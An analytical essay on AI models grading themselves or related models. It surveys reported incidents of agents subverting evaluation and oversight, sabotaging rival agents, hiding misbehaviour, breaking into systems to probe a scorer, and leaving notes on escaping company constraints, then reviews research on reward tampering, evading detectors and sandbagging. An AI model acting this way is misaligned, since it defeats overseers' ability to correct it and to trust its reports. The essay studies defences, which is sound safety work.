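On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must before they first sell shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports two disclosures from the filing. The first is that models, including Anthropic's own, have been involved in incidents in which AI systems tried to interfere with, manipulate or subvert the mechanisms used to evaluate, grade or oversee models. The second is that AI systems assigned to assess other models have shown misaligned behaviour.

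Both statements describe things that have already happened, which makes them stronger than warnings about what could go wrong. Such warnings take up much of the filing's 93 pages of risk factors, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Companies have to disclose risks to investors, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says they commonly list many.

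Still, the statements are too general to support firm conclusions. The mechanisms that "grade" models could be training rewards, safety tests or both. The incidents could have happened in laboratory exercises rather than production training. A misbehaving assessor could have been too lenient, too harsh, or have done something unrelated to its scores.

In one of Anthropic's own experiments, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026), Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. Anthropic also saw agents hide their bad behaviour from the evaluation and make other agents' evaluations worse.

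A model can benefit from lowering a rival's score when training compares attempts with each other. Suppose four attempts each score 0.5, so each has an advantage of zero. If one attempt lowers another's score to 0.1, the mean falls to 0.4 and the remaining three each have an advantage of 0.1. The attempt that did this gains no more than the other two, but training still reinforces the sabotage. Anthropic's experiment used controlled, extreme conditions to draw out dangerous tendencies, and was not a training run of this kind.

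Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to hand more of this work to its models. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* identifies "closing the loop", or having models improve their successors, as the core business plan, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. In a passage of the filing quoted by CBS News, Anthropic also warns that models could pass on flaws to future models and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". IBTimes UK adds that the company's monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

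### Claude as a judge of Claude

Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them. The test is described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published account of the model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism. The bias was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 4.6 fell between those two models and Haiku 4.5.

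This makes a large average bias towards Claude's name unlikely in the two stronger models, but they could be lenient in other ways. A judge that recognises Claude's style might favour the text whatever its label, so changing the label would make little difference. Shared blind spots wouldn't show up either, because they lead a judge to accept a wrong answer whoever it thinks wrote it. A small average can also include a few large effects. For example, a bonus of 2 points on one transcript in ten raises the average by only 0.2.

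Anthropic also had Claude review a draft of its August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model answered in 24 minutes and began by acknowledging that it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models".

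Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but it also made criticisms, which Anthropic published. Claude found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Claude considered among the most informative. A reviewer that simply favoured its own family would probably not have raised these points. But we can't tell how lenient the review was without knowing how many problems it missed.

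METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provided an outside review without the access to Anthropic's internal records that the reviewer with the conflict of interest had. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's account in the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

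Anthropic has also used Claude to look for Claude's misbehaviour on a much larger scale. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

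Finding all four is a useful but weak check on the method. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four, so the result can't confidently rule out that the search misses half. The search was also unsuited to finding lenient rewards, since a grader can give full marks to a wrong answer without using the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

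### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI models broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer reports that the database contained answers to the test, but METR concluded in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

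OpenAI reported that the models became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information related to it, according to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026).

A model that understands its scorer can look for any answer the scorer will accept, including a wrong one, while a stolen answer key helps with one test. The July incident shows the same kind of interest in a scorer that Højmark and colleagues saw in the o3 checkpoints, but in a real environment and with much more serious consequences.

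The incident isn't evidence that the agents edited a reward. They hadn't written the scorer, so they had no conflict of interest as its authors. They were also versions of the models without the usual safeguards, and they were taking a test. The incident also doesn't show whether they valued the score for its own sake.

### When agents' code becomes the standard

A lenient reward could also develop without any model trying to raise its score. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI analysed a generic AI company based on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They used methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants that can find dangers even when every part of a system works correctly.

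Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes how any consistent blind spots in AI agents slowly get into the tests that are supposed to catch them. The code, tests and documentation that agents write build up in the company's codebase. Later agents consult that codebase for their own tasks, and human reviewers use it to judge what is normal.

Suppose an agent writes a grader for programming tasks that wrongly passes programs that run out of time. It also writes a test that requires the grader to pass such programs. Months later, another agent corrects the grader, and the test fails. A reviewer who trusts the test thinks the correction is a mistake and rejects it. Meanwhile, every model trained with the grader gets full marks for programs that never finish.

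The agent in this example has a conflict of interest if the grader trains its successor, but its mistake was an ordinary error unrelated to that conflict. If the company chooses between candidate models by their scores on such graders, it will tend to choose those that exploit the graders' mistakes, and the chosen model may then write the next graders. This process would select for leniency over months, rather than at every training step. It is a conjecture, and the Oxford and SaferAI analysis doesn't establish that it has happened.

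Human review may offer less protection than expected, because reviewers tend to accept the explanation an agent submits with its code. Zhou's judge had a similar weakness. It could solve the problems by itself but was swayed by the answer it was shown. Reviewers might be harder to sway if they decided what the code should do before reading the agent's explanation, but they would also work more slowly.

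Automated monitoring often comes too late to prevent a mistake. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has a model review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, roughly 30 minutes after the fact. At Anthropic, people review about thirty summaries a week from a layered monitoring system. A warning may therefore arrive after someone has merged the code. When a company adopts a new model, the monitor keeps applying rules made for the old one until someone updates them. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has since expanded its offline monitoring to cover most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

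The Oxford and SaferAI researchers relied on public descriptions of how companies are supposed to work, so they could identify possible failures but not how often they occur. Their method also assumes that people are doing their best under pressure, an assumption they acknowledge fails if an agent is actively gaming its controls.

Companies are also having models do more of the research meant to keep later models safe. Transformer reports that Anthropic has built agents that try to design evaluations and investigate new models, though these agents have many limitations. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to build a model that does this research as well as people do and that people can trust to do it.

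Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, argues that reinforcement learning discourages a model from pointing out problems in its own work, because it would be penalised for them. Transformer also cites a study which found that language models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are. Even if a model has no goals for its successor, these tendencies could make a useless change to the successor's training look like a success if the model both designs the change and measures whether it worked. An independent test would help, but many research questions have no known answer to test against.

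### How to find a lenient reward in production

None of these disclosures documents a production model writing a lenient reward for itself or its successor. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders would be unlikely to find out. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on risks from their internal use of models, but Transformer explains that they can file these reports privately and that the law sets no minimum standard for them. Companies may also delay voluntary disclosures. OpenAI waited at least ten weeks to reveal that an internal model had published benchmark results against its instructions.

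To establish such a case, a company would have to record which model wrote each grader and which models it was used to train, and compare the grader's verdicts with ground truth. If graders written by people accept 5% of wrong answers and graders written by a model accept 8%, the company would need to try about 1,060 wrong answers on each kind of grader for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In practice it would need more, because a single bad grader can account for many of the errors.

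Even a clear difference might only mean that the model is worse than people at writing graders. To test whether the model's stake matters, the company could have it write graders for the same tasks twice, once after being told that they will train its own successor and once after being told that they will train an unrelated model. Both sets of graders would score the same wrong answers. If the graders meant for the successor accepted more of them, the model would seem to be favouring its successor on purpose.

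Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. This suggests that a model can try to help later versions of itself, though leaving notes is different from writing a lenient reward.

However, the model might realise that the comparison is a test. According to Kumari, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The company also warns that a model could underperform on purpose to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Such a model could also write strict graders whenever it suspected a test. Researchers could look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but that evidence may be less reliable than it used to be. According to thezvi, Anthropic's risk report discloses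 extensive grading pressure on its models' reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, a model may learn to leave out anything incriminating.

Leniency that came from selection would need a different test, because it requires no motive and wouldn't depend on what anyone told the model. A company could keep a fixed set of wrong answers and score them with graders written by each new generation of its models. If the share of accepted answers kept rising, the graders would be getting more lenient, but this could have several causes. The company would therefore also need a line of models trained only on rewards that no model had written, to see whether the graders they wrote became more lenient too. Doing this with the largest models would be far too expensive, but a company could try it with small ones.

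## Designs that separate the roles, and what is known of each

A developer can separate a model from its reward in several ways. They can leave the grades the model gives out of the training update, give feedback on something other than what the model just did, or reward the model for judging itself accurately. They can also have a second model look for the first one's mistakes, or block the model's access to the scoring files. Each design breaks a different link between what the model does and the reward it receives, so each leaves open some other way of earning an undeserved reward.

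### Leaving grades out of the update

The simplest way to separate the roles takes a few lines of training code. The model still writes an answer and a grade, and the grade still sets the reward, but the update reinforces only the answer's tokens. Programmers call this stopping the gradient, because the gradient determines how an update changes the weights.

Take the model from the earlier example that gives 1.0 to 75% of its good answers and 25% of its bad ones, and 0.5 to the rest. Good answers receive 0.25 more on average than bad ones. If the update includes the grades, that difference shrinks to nothing as the model learns to give everything 1.0. If the update leaves them out, the difference stays at 0.25. When a share g of the answers are good, the push towards good answers is

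0.25 × g(1 − g)

which fades only when nearly all the answers are good (or nearly all are bad). This assumes that the model goes on grading as it did at the start, and that it finds some bad answers no more convincing than others. Neither assumption is safe over a long run.

Nobody has yet isolated the benefit of leaving the grade's tokens out of training. Africa and Ting trained on those tokens and Rentschler and Roberts did not, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and rewards. Rentschler and Roberts's model learned a great deal before its accuracy collapsed, so leaving out the grade seems to help, but not enough to prevent collapse.

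The drawback is that the model gets no practice at grading. A developer can train that skill separately, on answers whose quality people have already established. Similarly, the developer could reward a rubric for ranking known good answers above known bad ones, rather than for the score it yields, much as Nunez and Najafirad reward tests that separate good programs from bad.

Freezing the judge also prevents drift through shared weights, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, as it did in Zhou's experiment. A frozen judge may also fall behind a policy that has learned to solve harder problems.

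One compromise is to freeze the judge during each round and retrain it between rounds. This helps only if the retraining adds new information about which answers are correct. Yuan and colleagues replaced their judge every round, but each new judge was the latest policy, so nothing corrected the mistakes it shared with its predecessor.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

An agent that can corrupt its feedback needs a different remedy, because an action that tampers with the feedback can raise its own score. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose collecting feedback on an action other than the one the agent takes. The feedback is approval, the supervisor's numerical rating of an action, including its later consequences. Since approval already covers those consequences, the agent only has to maximise the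 next rating, so it gains nothing by preparing an opportunity to tamper later.

Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws one action to take and, independently, one action to ask about. Both come from the same policy.
3. It takes the first action, which may corrupt the feedback mechanism.
4. The supervisor's approval of the second action arrives through that mechanism.
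5. The update makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the number received.

Suppose the agent chooses with equal probability between an honest action that deserves an approval of 0.6 and a tampering action that deserves 0 but sets all feedback to 1.

| Action taken | Feedback when asked about the honest action | Feedback when asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0 |
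| Tampering | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In ordinary training, the agent gets feedback on the action it took, so honesty scores 0.6, tampering scores 1, and training favours tampering. Under decoupled approval, honesty averages 0.8 and tampering 0.5, so training favours honesty. Tampering still corrupts half of the feedback, but the inflated scores go to whichever action the agent happened to ask about.

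The supervisor only has to judge the tampering less useful than honest work, and doesn't have to recognise it as tampering. Having a person approve each action before the agent takes it could give the same protection, but the agent would have to wait at every step.

The proof that decoupling works assumes that corruption adds the same amount, c, to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about. The average update then contains an extra term, the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇ log π(k), where π(k) is the probability of asking about action k. The average of ∇ log π(k) is always zero because the probabilities must sum to 1, so the average update is the same as it would have been without corruption.

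Overwriting all feedback with 1 breaks this assumption, since it adds 0.4 to the honest action's approval and 1 to the tampering action's. If tampering instead added 1 to everything, the averages would be 1.1 and 0.5, and the difference would be the 0.6 that the supervisor intended. With overwriting, the difference is 0.6(1 − q), where q is the probability of tampering. This still favours honesty when q is below 1, but the difference is only 0.06 at q = 0.9. At q = 1 it is zero, so an agent that always tampered would learn nothing.

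Decoupling can fail outright when an action raises the feedback only for itself. Suppose tampering sets the feedback to 1 when the question is about tampering and changes nothing else. Feedback then averages 0.6 for the honest action and q for tampering, where q is the fraction of the time the agent tampers, so training favours tampering once q exceeds 0.6. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and suspect that decoupling still works while they are rare.

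Decoupled approval suits agents that might edit files or influence a supervisor, but it doesn't work for a model that writes a high grade under its own answer. That grade is part of the action, so it is included whenever the developer asks about the action, regardless of what the agent did in the meantime. For self-grading, the developer has to stop the gradient or take the grade from somewhere else.

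### Tests with a reward the agent can push around

In most simulated environments, the agent can't tamper with the channel that delivers its reward, so researchers can't see whether it would. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world without this protection. The world stores the reward as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can pick up, push or throw the blocks. Moving one block changes the next reward, and moving the other changes all later rewards as well.

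Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples gave a reward of 1, and a large one behind a locked door gave 10 and ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the stored reward ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
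| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%. An agent with a secure reward had the same 6% rate, presumably because it disturbed the blocks by accident. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling cut the rate from 26% to 12%. The corruption in this world doesn't fit the proof's assumption, so the method can work somewhat beyond the conditions the proof covers.

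The larger fall, from 78% to 18%, came before any decoupling, from training agents on immediate approval instead of long-run reward. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. How much decoupling adds will therefore depend on how often honest work gives an agent the chance to tamper with its reward, which is constantly for a coding agent that runs the tests all day.

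The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent that trained against its penalties learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. A detector's accuracy on old forms of tampering therefore poorly predicts how well it will work once training rewards the agent for evading it.

These results averaged only two runs per agent. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, so the supervisor was accurate by design. Training took roughly 100 million steps, and people could not supply approval on that scale. They would also find it harder to judge an action the agent never took, because they would have to imagine its consequences. For a language model, that might mean judging a plan for a month of research from its description.

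### Paying for an accurate self-assessment

A model can also grade itself, with rewards designed so that honest grading scores highest. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. They had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws.

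The researchers first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The verifier listed a proof's faults and gave it a score, and its reward fell as its score moved away from the experts'. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

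The model that writes the proofs, the generator, then has to assess each one in the same format. Its reward, provided it follows the format, is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the rating of its written assessment. If that assessment is sound, so that m = 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
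|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Whatever the quality of the proof, the generator gets the most reward when its own grade for the proof matches the verifier's. If a proof fails, the generator gets 0.24 for grading it as failed and nothing for grading it as correct. A correct proof gets at least 0.76 however the generator grades it, so deliberately writing bad proofs and grading them as failed brings less reward than writing correct ones.

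The formula rewards the generator for claiming its best guess, regardless of its confidence. If the generator assigns its proof a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, the term in brackets averages 0.6 for claiming 1, 0.5 for claiming 0.5 and 0.4 for claiming 0. The generator therefore does best by claiming a perfect score, even with substantial uncertainty. Replacing |s′ − s| with its square, and allowing any score between 0 and 1, would make 0.6 the best claim.

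A more serious limit is that s is the verifier's opinion. If the generator finds a fatal error that the verifier missed and honestly claims 0, it gets a reward of 0.76, but if it keeps quiet about the error and claims 1, it gets the full 1.00. Training therefore teaches the generator to predict the verifier's score, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is right.

The generator and verifier were closely related. In each iteration, the generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second iteration on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and verify proofs. In the last two iterations, the models also replaced the mathematicians in labeling new proofs. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed reports supported, or a 1 if no check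 found a genuine fault.

Repeated checking works well against errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check has a 5% chance of finding a particular error, 64 independent checks find it about 96% of the time. But if the verifier never detects that kind of error, 64 checks are no better than one. The flawed proof is then labelled correct, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, which suggests that this was not a large problem in two iterations.

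The strongest evidence comes from mathematicians outside the training loop, who graded the finished system's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof, which a generator that had merely learned to fool its verifier would not have done.

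These scores are for the whole system, including a search that kept 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and ran for up to 16 rounds. We can't tell from them how much the reward for honest self-assessment contributed. The method also suits proofs unusually well, because one can point to a fault in a proof. It would be harder for a meta-verifier to check a subjective criticism, such as that an essay is dull.

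### Attacking a rubric before training begins

A developer can look for loopholes in a rubric before any policy trains on it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor starts from a rubric that a language model wrote. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, decides whether the flaw is real and serious. If it is, a repairer revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that it preserves the other valid criteria. This continues for up to seven rounds, but stops early after three rounds in a row without an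 accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to choose the better of two answers in nine test sets. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones, and the best competing method reached 74.0%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from longer rubrics. When the attacker only described possible loopholes instead of writing out a complete bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%, perhaps because some of the repairs dealt with imaginary problems and penalised good answers.

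Better rubrics also led to better policies. A three-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on the original rubrics and 24.3% after training on the repaired ones. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 such settings. But GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers during training and GPT-4.1 judged the final comparisons, so some of the gain could come from preferences that the two related models share.

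One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by default, served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer under different instructions. None of these roles was trained on the outcome, so they had no conflict of interest, but they also had little diversity. If the model can't detect that a claim is false, the attacker is unlikely to use that claim and the quality judge would not confirm the flaw. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can enter the rubric.

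The attacker also has only a few attempts per rubric, while a policy in training makes thousands, so the method removes the loopholes that are easiest to find. A developer could combine it with Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes a badly worded criterion harder to exploit, but doesn't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

### Setting a verifier against a prover

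Unlike RubricArmor's attacker, which works from instructions, the prover in a prover-verifier game is trained against the verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the idea with a powerful but untrusted prover, which argues for an answer, and a weaker but trusted verifier, which tries to decide correctly. The prover's goal is to persuade the verifier, whether or not the answer is right. In theory, the game has good outcomes when the verifier moves first. It commits to a way of judging, and the prover then exploits any weakness, so the verifier does best to accept only what it can check.

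Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school mathematics. One model played both a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all the earlier provers.

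The verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with newly trained provers that had no helpful role. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack after the first round, for as long as the attacks lasted. The attacks could still fool those with a thousandth until the fourth round.

The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more accurately in later rounds, although only the small verifier had influenced the training. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained purely for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax, but that model's solutions had become almost unreadable.

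*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work again. A fixed solver finds the solution, and a translator learns to rewrite it in a form that the verifier can check. The translator made solutions more legible without reducing accuracy, but legibility was assessed qualitatively and still needs to be tested with human readers.

Setting a verifier against a prover fails if nobody outside the game can judge who won. A verifier rewarded for every rejection would reject everything, and one rewarded whenever the prover was satisfied would accept everything. Kirchner and colleagues avoided both problems by training the verifier on problems with known answers. But a verifier is hardly needed where the answers are known, so the method's value depends on whether skill at catching errors carries over to tasks without them. They left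 that question for later work.

It can also fail when the prover and verifier are too alike. With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier stopped becoming more robust from round to round, and the solutions were hard for people to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a model that judges itself is among the worst choices of verifier, because it is a copy of the prover. At the other extreme, training became unstable with a verifier 10,000 times smaller than the prover.

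### Protecting the files and the people

None of these designs helps if the agent can rewrite the score after the judge has produced it. Ordinary computer security can prevent much of this tampering. The developer can make the grader read-only or hide it from the agent, and run it under an account with permissions the agent lacks. The developer can also score code with a clean copy of the tests and have the environment record what the agent did. The protection has to cover everything the score depends on, including inputs such as the markers that an agent removed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

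Permissions can't stop a model from influencing the judgement of the person who rates it. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and gets the user hooked on games, because someone with simple wants is easier to satisfy. It does this without touching a reward file. The developer could ask for ratings from people who don't use the assistant, or have the user say in advance what they want from it. Either approach makes the feedback less informative about what the user wants now.

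Audits help with cheating that gets past the permissions. Suppose honest work earns 0.6, undetected cheating earns 1, and cheating that an audit catches costs the agent a penalty P. If an audit catches a share a of all cheating, the average reward for cheating is

1 − a(1 + P)

which is below 0.6 when a is greater than 0.4/(1 + P). Without a penalty, audits have to catch more than 40% of cheating. With a penalty of 9, they need to catch only 4%. The calculation treats all cheating as equally easy to catch, however. If the audit never notices one form of it, no penalty will discourage that form, and training will favour it over the others. The apple-collecting agent that moved both blocks a little at a time had found one.

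For this reason, a developer may prefer to keep some audits out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a model, so that the policy can't learn from them. The developer can still undo this benefit by retraining after every failed audit until a version passes. If each cheating version has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 65%.

Some cheating happens because the task is broken and honest work can't earn a reward. Designers could give the agent a way to report a faulty task or grader, with evidence that someone else can check, such as the name of a missing file. If every report earned a reward, the agent would file one whenever a task was hard, so the reward has to depend on whether the report proves correct. Someone other than the grader's author should decide whether it is correct, because the author would be judging their own work.

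Developers can also hide the policy's written reasoning from the grader. Training is then less likely to produce reasoning that merely looks good, and a separate monitor is more likely to find a plan to cheat written down. However, the grader can no longer mark down an answer whose reasoning reveals a trick. The separation is also incomplete, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and training on one may affect the other.

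### The designs compared

| Design | Link it breaks | Evidence | Main cost | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving grades out of the update | From the reward to the wording of the grade | Large early gains, then collapse; no direct comparison | No practice at grading | Drift and blind spots |
| Freezing the judge | From the policy's weights to the judge | No drift, but false positives rose from 65% to 89% in one round of Zhou's experiment | Judge falls behind the policy | Blind spots |
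| Decoupled approval | From an action to the feedback on it | Uesato and colleagues: tampering fell from 18% to 6% | Accurate approval of actions not taken | Actions that raise only their own score |
| Paying for accurate self-assessment | From overclaiming to reward | Shao and colleagues: proofs that experts graded highly | Expert labels and heavy checking | Errors that the verifier also misses |
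| Attacking the rubric first | From known loopholes to reward | Yang and colleagues: accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1% | Many model calls per rubric | Flaws that attacker and quality judge both miss |
| Prover-verifier games | From convincing errors to reward | Kirchner and colleagues: verifiers became harder to fool | Known answers and some accuracy | Failure when the two sides are equally strong |
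| Permissions and audits | From the agent to the stored reward | A detector missed tampering in 46% of episodes after training against it | Staff time and slower work | Influence on people and on unprotected inputs |

A developer could combine designs from the table by freezing the judge, leaving grades out of the update and protecting the files in the same training run. The first two require very few extra resources. The figures come from tasks as different as picking up apples and proving theorems, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

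### If the separate judge makes the same mistakes

Separating the roles may accomplish little if the new judge is another language model with similar training, since even models from different companies share many errors. On this view, the judge's errors cause most of the harm, not its conflict of interest, and separating the roles leaves many of those errors in place.

I think this objection is largely right about designs that only rearrange language models. Separating the roles can stop a policy from corrupting information about quality, but it can't create that information. The more successful designs all got some of it from an outside source. Shao and colleagues started with proofs that mathematicians had scored, Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key, and the approval in the apple-collecting experiment came from a network with access to the true reward.

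Few correct answers may be needed, though, since Rentschler and Roberts kept training nearly stable by showing the judge the correct answer on only 1% of prompts. A developer can also choose judges that make different kinds of errors, for instance by running the code or by having the judge commit to its own answer before it reads the policy's. For tasks where neither is possible, such as judging advice, periodic checks by experts seem to be the main option, but they are expensive, and a persuasive answer can mislead even experts.

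Removing the conflict of interest is worthwhile even if the judge is still fallible. A developer can measure and correct the errors of a judge with fixed blind spots. If training also pushes the judge towards leniency, its measured error rate becomes a poor guide to its later error rate.

### If a model cares how its grades are used

Most of these designs work by changing what training reinforces. That would do little to stop the future model that Africa and Ting warn of, which inflates its grades to influence whether a developer deploys it. A frozen copy might have the same motive if it cared about what happens to related models.

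The most direct response is to also stop using a model's self-grades to decide whether to deploy it. The model then has no incentive to inflate them, provided none of its other goals depend on them. A company can base its release decision on tests that neither the model nor any related model scored, and use self-grades only for small matters such as choosing which of two drafts to show. But this separation is becoming harder to maintain, because companies are handing more evaluation to models as people can't keep up with it.

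When a model has to judge the work of related models, the developer can hide whose work it is and what depends on the verdict. The developer can also mix in answers of known quality, and use a weaker or older judge that is less capable of carrying out a plan to favour related models. The judge might still recognise a related model's style or spot the planted answers. But to avoid detection, it would have to identify the planted answers correctly, because leniency towards those would count against it.

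Rewarding accurate self-assessment is riskier. It could give a model a habit of honest grading that carries over to unchecked work, or it could teach the model to be accurate only when a check seems likely. The two would look the same in training. The second possibility is a serious concern because the honesty of the late o3 checkpoint studied by Højmark and colleagues depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.
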